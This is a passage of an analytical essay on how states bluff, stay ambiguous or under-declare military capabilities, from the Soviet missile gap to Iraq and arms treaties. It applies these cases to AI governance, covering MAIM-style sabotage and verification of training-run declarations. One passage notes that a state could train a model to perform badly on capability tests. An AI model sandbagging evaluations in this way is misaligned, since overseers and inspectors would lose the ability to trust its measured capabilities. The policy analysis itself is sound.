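| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | with majority | 640 | 91 |
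| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | with majority | 250 | 91 |

In September 1961 the majority's range for mid-1963 finally included the true figure. Launch complexes took at least a year and a half to build, so analysts who could find the construction sites knew roughly how many launchers the Soviets could have two years later. The Air Force still dissented, but it had to lower its mid-1961 estimate to about 50.

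Satellites were less help with longer forecasts, which depended on what Soviet leaders would decide next. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that later in the 1960s American analysts tended instead to underestimate the future Soviet force, because they did not realise how much Moscow would sacrifice to match or exceed the American one.

### What the bluff earned and cost Moscow

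The bluff made the Soviet Union look like the leading missile power for about four years, but Khrushchev seems to have gained little, if anything, from it. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms, which would have ended their rights in West Berlin, and he made some of his loudest missile boasts that winter. The NATO countries refused, and the deadline passed.

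Khrushchev's exaggeration may have given the Soviet ICBM force some protection. An American surprise attack could have destroyed its four launchers, and they were safer if Washington thought there were dozens. But the Soviets could also deter an attack with bombers that could reach the United States and, by the September 1961 estimate, 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Most of these were within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so Khrushchev's claims of great striking power were largely true for cities such as Paris and Bonn.

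After the 1957 ICBM test and Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and, according to Bird and Bird, was ahead by 1961 and probably from the start. It is uncertain how much of this build-up the bluff caused, because Sputnik alone would have alarmed Americans and the Air Force already wanted more bombers and missiles. But the false numbers made it harder for Eisenhower to refuse them. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson, who had chaired a hostile hearing on the missile gap as a senator in January 1960, said, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

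The bluff also failed at a bad time for Khrushchev. In September 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, Kennedy learned how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had. Many historians think this weakness was one reason Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba the next year.

### An American deception plan

Twenty years later the US Army prepared a deception of its own. Its Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it, without the nuclear explosive that earlier interceptors carried. The Army ran four tests in 1983 and 1984, and the interceptor hit its target only in the last one.

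In 1993 former Reagan administration officials told a newspaper that the fourth test had been rigged. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* that, according to scientists on the project, the rigging was meant to keep Congress paying for missile defence. Congress asked GAO, its audit office, to investigate.

GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed, but not that it had produced the hit in the fourth test. For the first two tests, the Army had equipped the target so that a near miss would look like a collision. It wanted the Soviets to overrate American missile defences and hoped to influence arms control talks. The plan did not affect the result of either test, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. Some of the equipment was still on the target in the fourth test, but the data were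 consistent with a real collision, and the interceptor's infrared sensor had guided it to the target.

GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier for that sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the test. That seems too lenient, because the Defense Department never told Congress about the change. A legislator who heard only that the interceptor had found and hit its target would have thought the sensor more capable than the test had shown.

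Congress did not know about the deception plan either. The Army meant to mislead Moscow, but Soviet officials and American legislators would have heard the same announcement. If the interceptor had passed close enough for the plan to work, the Defense Department would have had to let Congress believe in a false success or tell some members the truth and risk a leak.

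## Deliberate ambiguity about whether a capability exists

States sometimes bluff by claiming a capability they lack, as Khrushchev did when he announced mass production of missiles the Soviet Union barely had. They can also influence rivals without claiming anything. A state with a policy of opacity has the capability but never confirms it, as Israel has done with nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A state with a policy of ambiguity withholds the evidence that would settle the question, whether or not it has the capability. Iraq did this before the American-led invasion of 2003. The Iraqi government truthfully said it had no banned weapons, but few other governments believed it, partly because it had obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this.

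### Israel's nuclear opacity

Much of what outsiders know about Israel's policy of nuclear ambiguity comes from the historian Avner Cohen, who interviewed more than 150 people because he could find few Israeli documents. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Avner Cohen’s Interview* (2018), Cohen says Israel developed the bomb and kept quiet about it as a compromise between two groups of leaders. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, wanted the bomb because he thought a small country with hostile neighbours could rely on nobody else. Others, including the future prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, expected the neighbours to build their own, and a single bomb on Tel Aviv could have ended the state.

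Silence also protected Israel's nuclear programme in its early years. From 1965, Israeli leaders worried that Egypt would attack the Dimona reactor if it concluded that Israel was close to having a bomb, and Egyptian aircraft flew over the site twice in May 1967.

Since the mid-1960s, Israel has repeatedly promised that it will not be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East (Cohen, *Israel's NC3 Profile*). The promise depends on the meaning of "introduce". *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes an argument about the word in November 1968, when the Pentagon official Paul Warnke was negotiating a sale of Phantom jets with Rabin, then Israel's ambassador. Warnke thought that having nuclear weapons counted as introducing them, but Rabin said that a country also had to test them and declare them publicly. Warnke later told Cohen that this answer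 made him realise Israel already had the bomb. A country without one would have had little use for such a narrow definition.

Richard Nixon became president two months later. Burr and Cohen (2014) report that nearly all his senior officials saw the Israeli programme as a threat, but Nixon would not use the jets to pressure Israel. On 26 September 1969 he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. No record of the conversation has surfaced, so historians must infer what they agreed from later documents. In one, the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote that Nixon had mainly asked for "no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and no test programme. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted, openly or tacitly, that Israel could already build the weapons.

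When the Americans asked Israel to promise not to possess nuclear weapons, Rabin instead assured them that it would not "become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing them, and Rabin replied only that Israel preferred its own wording. In February 1970 he told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the White House then ended the annual American visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, who were still trying to arrange another. In 1975 the State Department declined to tell Congress that Israel certainly had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

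Opacity has not kept Israel's nuclear weapons secret, but it controls how other governments have to respond to them. The National Security Archive cites an unofficial estimate of 80 warheads, based on leaks from American intelligence. Israel's enemies can take the arsenal into account without a public announcement pushing them to build their own, and American presidents can avoid punishing an ally for something it has never admitted. Cohen credits the policy with helping Israel remain the only nuclear power in its region for half a century, though he also allows for luck. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

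The policy harms Israeli democracy. Cohen published his first book on the subject without submitting it to the military censor. When the Hebrew edition appeared, his publisher advised him to stay away because he might be arrested, and officials later questioned him for many hours but never charged him. The arrangement also exposes the United States to accusations of a double standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* summarises Cohen's 2010 conclusion that opacity is obsolete. *Israel and the Nuclear Threat* (Beres, 2026) argues that Israel should consider ending it for a different reason, to make its deterrent more credible. Since Israel's enemies already assume that the weapons exist, any gain in credibility would have to come from what Israel could then say about when it would use them.

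### Iraq's unanswered question

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for these weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had also apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. But it had done much of this secretly, without inspectors present, so it later had trouble proving what it had done.

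Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. This account comes from a study by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, cited in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), that used captured records and interviews with Iraqi officials. An Iraqi general, Hamdani, called Saddam's approach "deterrence by doubt". The Iraq Survey Group likewise concluded that Saddam wanted to keep Iran, Israel and opponents at home unsure whether Iraq had the weapons.

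Saddam had other reasons to resist inspections. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, note that even many members of Iraq's ruling circle believed he had the weapons, so opening everything to inspectors would have weakened him at home and among Arab states. He also expected his regime to survive a war, because he did not believe foreign ground forces would reach the heart of the country.

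Historians disagree about how far Iraq used doubt as a strategy. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraqi records, attributes much of the country's mixed behaviour to fear of punishment for past cheating and to the regime's difficulty in getting its own officials to cooperate. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. That fits deterrence by doubt, but it also fits a simpler fear that inspectors would expose weak points in Iraq's ordinary defences. His refusal to remove all doubt is good evidence that he saw some value in it, but much weaker evidence that a decade of obstruction followed a single plan.

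American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. In September 2002, under pressure, Saddam agreed to admit inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were inconclusive. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US government would no longer accept even a small chance that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon and pass it to terrorists. It demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed, and it invaded when Iraq did not provide that proof.

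### Why doubt can replace weapons

Baliga and Sjöström ask whether the world would be safer if every state had to accept inspections. Their model has a big power with advanced weapons and a small power without them. The small power can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and the big power can't see whether it has paid for one. Then the small power decides whether to admit inspectors, who are cheap and never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

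The small power doesn't know which of three types the big power is. A dove never attacks, a hawk always attacks, and an opportunist attacks only if its opponent is unarmed. The big power is also unsure about the small power, which has a small chance of being "crazy", Baliga and Sjöström's term for a state that might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists.

That small chance explains why even an armed state may refuse inspections. In this model, a crazy state would gain more than a normal one from avoiding an attack, so the big power may suspect that any state that volunteers to show its weapons is crazy, and attack it. An unarmed state also refuses, because opportunists would attack if they knew it was unarmed. Refusal therefore doesn't show whether a state is armed, unlike in simpler theories of disclosure, where anyone with good evidence shows it and the audience treats silence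 as bad news. Given this uncertainty, opportunists with little to gain from an attack hold back.

Suppose the small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The big power has a 40% chance of being a dove, 50% of being an opportunist and 10% of being a hawk. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed state faces a 60% chance of attack and an armed one 10%. Building reduces the small power's expected loss from 6 to 4.3, so it always builds.

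If nobody can inspect, a successful programme no longer prevents an attack and only reduces the damage by 4. Since a programme succeeds half the time, it is worth its cost of 1 only if the chance of attack exceeds 50%. If the small power never built, opportunists would attack freely and building would be worthwhile, but if it always built, enough of them would hold back to make building a waste. In equilibrium, the small power builds some of the time and the chance of attack is 50%.

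| | Inspectors reveal everything | Nobody can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal small power builds | 100% | 41% |
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 23% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 10% | 50% |
| A normal small power's expected loss | 4.3 | 5 |

The second column also depends on the big power's payoffs. Here the small power has a 10% chance of being crazy, and attacking an armed opponent lowers the big power's payoff by an extra 10. Leaving weapons in place lowers that payoff by 1 if the small power is normal and by 11 if it is crazy. Opportunists' gains from attacking are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and inspections reduce payoffs by a negligible amount.

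Ambiguity more than halves the chance that the small power is armed, which is why Baliga and Sjöström call it a substitute for weapons. But some opportunists attack a state they would have left alone had they known it was armed. In this example, those mistakes leave the small power worse off than under full inspection. With other numbers, both sides can gain from ambiguity. But if weapons are expensive enough, the small power won't build them even under inspection, so the big power has no reason to tolerate ambiguity.

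The big power can use talk to get information when it needs it most. A hawkish or dovish big power has already made up its mind, so it sends a conciliatory message that encourages the small power not to build. Opportunistic big powers that would benefit most from knowing whether the small power is armed send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections. The small power then builds, and it admits inspectors if the programme works. Sending either message takes no resources, but the messages carry information because a tough one makes an armed opponent more likely, and only some opportunists accept that risk. This stops working if hawks are too common, because the small power would no longer trust a conciliatory message.

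Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, doubt that ambiguity is often so beneficial, noting that 190 countries had joined the NPT and only four remained outside. In their model, the big power can pay the small one to disarm, and does so more readily when it can verify the disarmament. Ambiguity still benefits both sides in some circumstances, but inspections lead to peace more often. The NPT's membership only modestly supports this finding, since many members never wanted a bomb and had no ambiguity to exploit.

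### When doubt invites a preventive war

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist attacks because it thinks its opponent is weak. The model therefore fits Saddam's reasoning about Iran much better than it fits the American decision to invade Iraq, since the United States thought Iraq was becoming strong. Baliga and Sjöström mention a "tough dove", which would attack only an armed opponent, but leave it out of the main model, along with cases in which several powers watch the same small state. Saddam faced both problems, because the doubts about his weapons that might restrain Iran gave the United States a reason to attack.

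In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model the American side. In Fearon's commitment problem, one state grows stronger whatever anyone does. In their model, the state decides whether to build a weapon that would make it stronger, which takes time. If its rival can see the work, the threat of attack deters the state from starting, and peace follows. If the work is hard to detect, the state may try to finish in secret, and its rival may strike without conclusive evidence. War becomes more likely as detection gets worse, and as the weapon's effect on the balance of power grows relative to the losses expected from a preventive war. They think this explains why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which had an actual nuclear programme but could inflict terrible damage with conventional weapons.

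Lake (2013), replying to Debs and Monteiro, welcomed their work as an addition to bargaining theory. Lake had earlier argued that the 2003 Iraq War also required irrational decisions, since American leaders ignored evidence that Iraq had disarmed, while Saddam misjudged their resolve and sent mixed signals to several audiences. Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam had addressed several audiences for over a decade without being invaded. This is a fair point about the war's timing, but a long-standing policy can become dangerous when a rival grows less tolerant of risk. Clear proof that Iraq had disarmed would have made the US government's case for war much weaker.

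Jelnov and colleagues also study a big power that wants to destroy another state's bomb if there is one and otherwise prefers peace. In their model, ambiguity never makes a state less likely to build a bomb, and often makes it more likely. The big power may attack a state that has no bomb, even when its own spies correctly report this, because the state refuses to open its facilities.

These models disagree about inspections mainly because they make different assumptions about what a rival would do if it found no weapon. An opportunist would exploit the state's weakness, so inspections push the state to arm, but a rival that fears only the weapon would be reassured and leave the state alone.

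### A state that won't describe its unreleased AI

The same distinction matters for a government that declines to say how capable its unreleased AI systems are. If it is behind and its rivals would exploit its weakness, silence may protect it and reduce the pressure on it to catch up. If its rivals mostly fear being overtaken, silence may lead them to assume the worst and respond with sabotage or a faster programme of their own.

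Baliga and Sjöström's case for ambiguity probably applies less well to AI than to nuclear weapons. It depends on doubt leading a state not to build, but AI also has civilian uses that help pay for it. In the example above, if such income cut the programme's net cost from 1 to below 0.7, the small power would always build, even without inspections. Ambiguity would then cause mistakes without reducing the number of armed states. The big power in the model can also only attack or do nothing, whereas a government worried about a rival's AI can speed up its own research. This is far less risky than war, so doubt is less likely to make the government hold back.

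AI would also be harder to inspect. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors definitively answer a yes-or-no question, whereas AI capability is a matter of degree and testers can't easily prove that an AI system lacks an ability. A government that wanted to end the doubt might be unable to, much as Iraq struggled to prove it had destroyed its weapons.

Israeli-style opacity about AI would be difficult for a different reason. Israel kept its nuclear programme inside state bodies and used censorship to limit what its citizens published. Much of the most advanced AI is built by private companies, which have to impress investors and customers. Rivals can also use the companies' released models to estimate their minimum capabilities, so a government's silence can hide only how much more capable the unreleased models are.

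## Looking strong for deterrence and weak for arms limits

A government that wants to deter an attack gains by looking strong. If it also joins a treaty that caps its forces, it gains by declaring few of them, since it doesn't have to scrap what it leaves out. The two aims conflict because the rival it hopes to deter is usually also the one it negotiates with. States have coped by showing off some features of a weapon while understating others, by telling their own diplomats less than their generals knew, and by refusing to give figures at all.

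The direction of the bias also depends on how the treaty sets its limits. A common ceiling gives states a reason to understate their capabilities, but a freeze at declared levels can lead them to overstate so that they have room to grow.

### Battleships of 35,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each new battleship to a "standard displacement" of 35,000 tons, meaning its weight when ready for sea but without fuel. Italy, which had signed the treaty, began the Littorio and the Vittorio Veneto in 1934 and declared them at 35,000 tons, but each actually displaced about 40,000. Germany began the Bismarck and the Tirpitz in 1936 and reported the same figure to Britain, with which it had a naval agreement. The Bismarck actually displaced about 41,000 tons and the Tirpitz about 42,000.

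Some of this was honest error, because designers had to estimate a ship's weight years before it was finished. Britain's King George V, designed to the same limit, came out at almost 37,000 tons. But the German and Italian overruns were about three or four times as large, and the designers knew of them in advance. The deception did little to weaken deterrence, since a rival could see a battleship's length and guns but not the thickness of its armour.

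The naval treaties made no provision for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that governments thought they could rely on spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. In 1932 the British Admiralty accepted that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but expected that a "large excess would be readily detected". That was too confident, since British naval intelligence broadly accepted Germany's figure for the Bismarck before the war. But the Admiralty was right that nobody could easily hide a whole battleship, and the combined excess on the two German ships was little more than a third of one.

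Japan stayed silent instead. It stopped observing the treaty limits at the end of 1936 and the next year began the Yamato, which would displace more than 60,000 tons. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the limit. Japan refused to say, so the three countries raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They correctly inferred from the refusal that Japan was exceeding the limit, but they badly underestimated the ship's size.

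### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Pact gave no figures for its own forces until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops (Brady 1981, in *Negotiating European Security*). NATO's estimate of the Pact's troops was more than 150,000 higher. In a briefing that August, the CIA (1976) counted 950,000 ground troops for the Pact and 790,000 for NATO.

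The number mattered because each side would have to withdraw its troops above the ceiling. By its own count, the Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 troops, not many more than NATO's 91,000. By NATO's count, the Pact would have to withdraw more than 260,000.

The gap could have come from different counting rules rather than lying. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, whereas the Pact counted those who did work that armies normally do, so a uniformed soldier who built railways might appear only in NATO's total. In 1978 the two sides exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that they disagreed most about Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for numbers by division. The Pact refused, complaining that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000. Different counting rules would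 produce a steady gap like this, but so would deliberately leaving out the same troops every time.

NATO governments had their own reasons to prefer a high count of Pact troops. The Nixon administration had used the talks to resist pressure in Congress to bring American troops home, and a large Pact lead justified asking the Pact for larger cuts. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned*, NATO announced in December 1976 that Pact armies still outnumbered its own by more than 150,000 men, but it did not publish the figures it had presented in the talks. The Western count was also less certain than it looked. Three months before the talks opened, White House staff learned that the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet ground forces in the area by at least 70,000.

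Moscow withheld military information even from its own negotiators. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant recalls that not even top ambassadors knew their country's military doctrine, beyond the claim that it was defensive. Such diplomats could sincerely defend a low figure. Soviet military leaders were also less confident than Western audiences supposed. Bluth, who used newly opened archives, finds that in the 1980s they thought the balance of conventional forces was shifting towards the West.

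By 1988 the Pact was preparing to publish its figures. RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records that in July the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, privately told his colleagues the figures had to be exact, because NATO already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He said Western intelligence would notice if the published figures were too low, and inspectors would find out on the spot if the Pact inflated them to make up for what it lacked.

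The Pact released its data in January 1989. The figures still differed significantly from NATO's, especially on NATO's own strength, but *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted an American official who said they were "in the right ballpark". The Vienna talks ended days later without an agreement, and a new negotiation led to a treaty with on-site inspections in 1990. Yazov's argument is good evidence that the prospect of being caught improved the figures, since he had no need to impress anyone in that room. By then Moscow also had another reason to improve them, because it wanted large cuts for the sake of its economy.

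### Missiles that both sides could count

The Soviets had been just as secretive about their nuclear forces. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972, the Americans supplied the figures for both sides. A Soviet general reportedly asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his delegation.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, included a data base in which each country declared its own forces. By most accounts it was the first time that Moscow had done this. The treaty documents, reproduced by FAS (1979), give these numbers for the day of signing:

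| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which for missiles with several warheads | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which for missiles with several warheads | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 from 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 by its own declaration. Declaring fewer would have gained it little, because American satellites could count silos, submarines and bombers. The declaration is therefore weak evidence that the Soviets would have been candid about anything satellites couldn't see, such as missiles in storage.

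The two sides disagreed about the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber. The Americans could see and count the aircraft, but they could not tell from a count how far it could fly. Some American officials believed it could reach the United States, which would have made it a heavy bomber. The Soviets said it was a medium-range aircraft, and it was not counted as a heavy bomber. President Leonid Brezhnev gave President Jimmy Carter a separate written statement about it and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

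### How much a state can afford to show

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive for everyone. In their theory, states refuse because inspectors checking for compliance may also find out where a state's defences are weak or which sites to bomb. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

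Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 15 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40%, where the expected loss (0.4 × 15) equals the expected gain (0.6 × 10). If spies alone provide a 20% chance, the state must also admit inspectors. Each 10 percentage points the inspectors add gives the rival information worth 1 in a war, and the rival will break the agreement once that information is worth more than 5. Any chance of detection between 40% and 70% then works. If each 10 points gave away information worth 3, the rival would break the agreement at about 37%, short of the 40% needed, so no level of inspection would work.

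The theory also implies that if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

For evidence, Coe and Vaynman compare the naval treaties with the failure to limit armies and air forces in the same years. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so spying was not enough to verify limits. The Allies had already shown in defeated Germany that intrusive inspections could work. But Britain would not accept them for itself, partly because they would have revealed its weakness. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. In 1933 officials worried that inspections would show France that Britain's promise to help defend it was worthless.

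Inspections were also a sticking point in the Cold War. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting. A 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers failed too. The Soviets rejected inspections, and American officials privately concluded that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded because satellites had made inspections unnecessary. Satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited launchers.

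The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is their best example of inspections that became acceptable. It banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

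Comparing similar proposals that failed and then succeeded is a sensible test, but other things changed besides monitoring. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse. Officials also weren't always sincere about inspections. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would say no. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. So a government that refuses inspectors may have no violation to hide, as Coe and Vaynman argue was true of Iraq, but its stated fear of espionage may still be an excuse.

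### Why a leader in AI might want to look behind

One proposal for managing AI competition would give the leading state another reason to understate its progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a rival could dominate everyone else, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this, no state would dare to try. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

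The sabotage could begin with hackers or insiders who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, although keeping it stable would take work.

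Under MAIM, a state that looks close to dominance invites sabotage, so it should want its own AI to look ordinary. But its own threats of sabotage work only if rivals believe it could disable their projects. It would struggle to make those threats credible while hiding its AI's strength, because demonstrating that its AI could break into a rival's best-defended computers would also show how good that AI was.

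The most direct objection is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, reveal little about new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model it had developed at much lower cost than leading American ones. A government might miss such an advance and act too late, or see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies could report it, the work may be spread over many laboratories, and spies sent to measure a rival's progress could also steal its methods. The article adds that a leading state might rationally spread false information to make itself look less advanced.

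*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spying alone. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a project complied. AI Frontiers replies that such tools don't exist yet and may come too late.

A defender of MAIM could also argue that fear of attack is enough to deter. A state that can't prove its project is harmless has reason to hold back, even if its rivals see very little. But rivals that see little are more likely to attack by mistake, and a state that expects such an attack has more reason to hide its work than to abandon it. Understating its capabilities wouldn't reliably protect the state either, since rivals that expected this would ignore the claim and might judge the state by its data centres instead.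 The objection is therefore most serious for sudden advances in method.

### What a state would leave out of an AI declaration

Daley imagines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access when they didn't match. A state that wanted to under-declare would have several ways to do it.

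| What a state could leave out | What might reveal it | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A secret data centre | Chip inventories, satellite images, power use | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| A large run split among several firms or countries | Combined records from all the sites | Sites in countries outside the agreement |
| A method that needs less computing power | Inspection of the code, or tests of the model | Exposes trade secrets; tests can miss abilities |
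| Extra ability gained by giving a finished model more computing power | Monitoring of how the state uses its models | Reaches into military and intelligence work |
| AI on board drones and other weapons | Inspection of the weapons | Few militaries would allow it |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about verifying rules on AI in data centres. They expect satellites and spies to reveal only the broad shape of a rival's programme, such as its investment in chips and power. They think rules about what the chips compute can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work, even assuming that states can split training among small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Under one scheme, monitoring hardware in data centres would send records to a computing facility that both sides had checked, and the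 facility would confirm compliance without revealing anything else. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

A state would be most tempted to leave out a better training method, because it could do so without making a false declaration. If a new method cut the computing power needed by nine-tenths, a model that once required twice the threshold would require only a fifth of it. The state would have nothing to declare, and every record would be accurate. As with the Backfire bomber in SALT II, both sides could agree on the count and still disagree about capabilities. Tests of the finished model would help, but a state could train the model to do badly on them.

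If the agreement instead froze each side's stock of chips at its declared level, a state might declare chips it had only ordered, to leave itself room to expand. Inspectors could catch this more easily, because they could ask to see the chips.

Better monitoring would not necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. Daley warns that a rival could use AI to infer from even simple records of chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A state that feared this would offer less data, leaving its rival less sure of its compliance and more inclined to demand intrusive checks. Daley therefore wants checs that prove compliance without revealing anything else and let the inspected state see exactly what information leaves the building. The INF sensor did something similar for missiles, but Daley thinks it is unproven that this could be done for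 AI against a determined government.

Inspectors may also discover an undeclared run too late to stop it, after the state has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore proposes monitoring during training, quick procedures for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties agreed in advance. He concedes that these measures would matter only if both sides wanted a warning of each other's progress. A state that thought its lead could become permanent would have no reason to sign an agreement.

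## Discounting official statistics from secretive states

The Soviet Union published figures on national income, industry and harvests, but no treaty ever obliged it to let foreigners audit its factories. Western governments knew the figures were too favorable but still relied on them to judge how large an army the country could afford. The economists who corrected the figures developed methods that others have since used on China's national accounts, and some of these methods would also work on official figures about AI.

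### How Soviet output grew on paper

A Soviet factory director's pay depended on meeting the output target that Moscow set for the factory. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of accounting fraud based on Soviet court and party records, reports that missing a month's target by one percentage point cost the director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. Many directors therefore reported goods that didn't exist. In proven cases where the records give a figure, the fraud averaged more than a fifth of the target.

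In November 1960, officials in one district of western Ukraine issued receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that local farms were supposed to deliver in the spring. The state buying office paid the farms 680,000 roubles. The farms had nothing to deliver when spring came, so they "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. The records showed that the farms had met their target and the buying office had sold 2,000 tons at a profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the workers of eastern Ukraine never received the potatoes.

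Prices distorted the totals much more. By official figures, Soviet national income grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950, and industrial output more than elevenfold. The main Western estimates were two- to threefold and three- to sevenfold, respectively. Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, traces much of the difference to the "unchanged prices of 1926/27", which planners used so that no factory could meet its target just by charging more. Products invented later had no 1926 price, so they were listed at roughly their initial production cost, which was high because output was still small and inflation had already pushed up the cost of wages and materials.

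Suppose a factory makes 100 tractors a year, listed at 1,000 roubles each, then switches to a slightly better model listed at 3,000. If it still makes 100 a year, its official output triples. Some of that increase may be justified, because the new model would have been very expensive to build in 1926, but nobody could observe how expensive.

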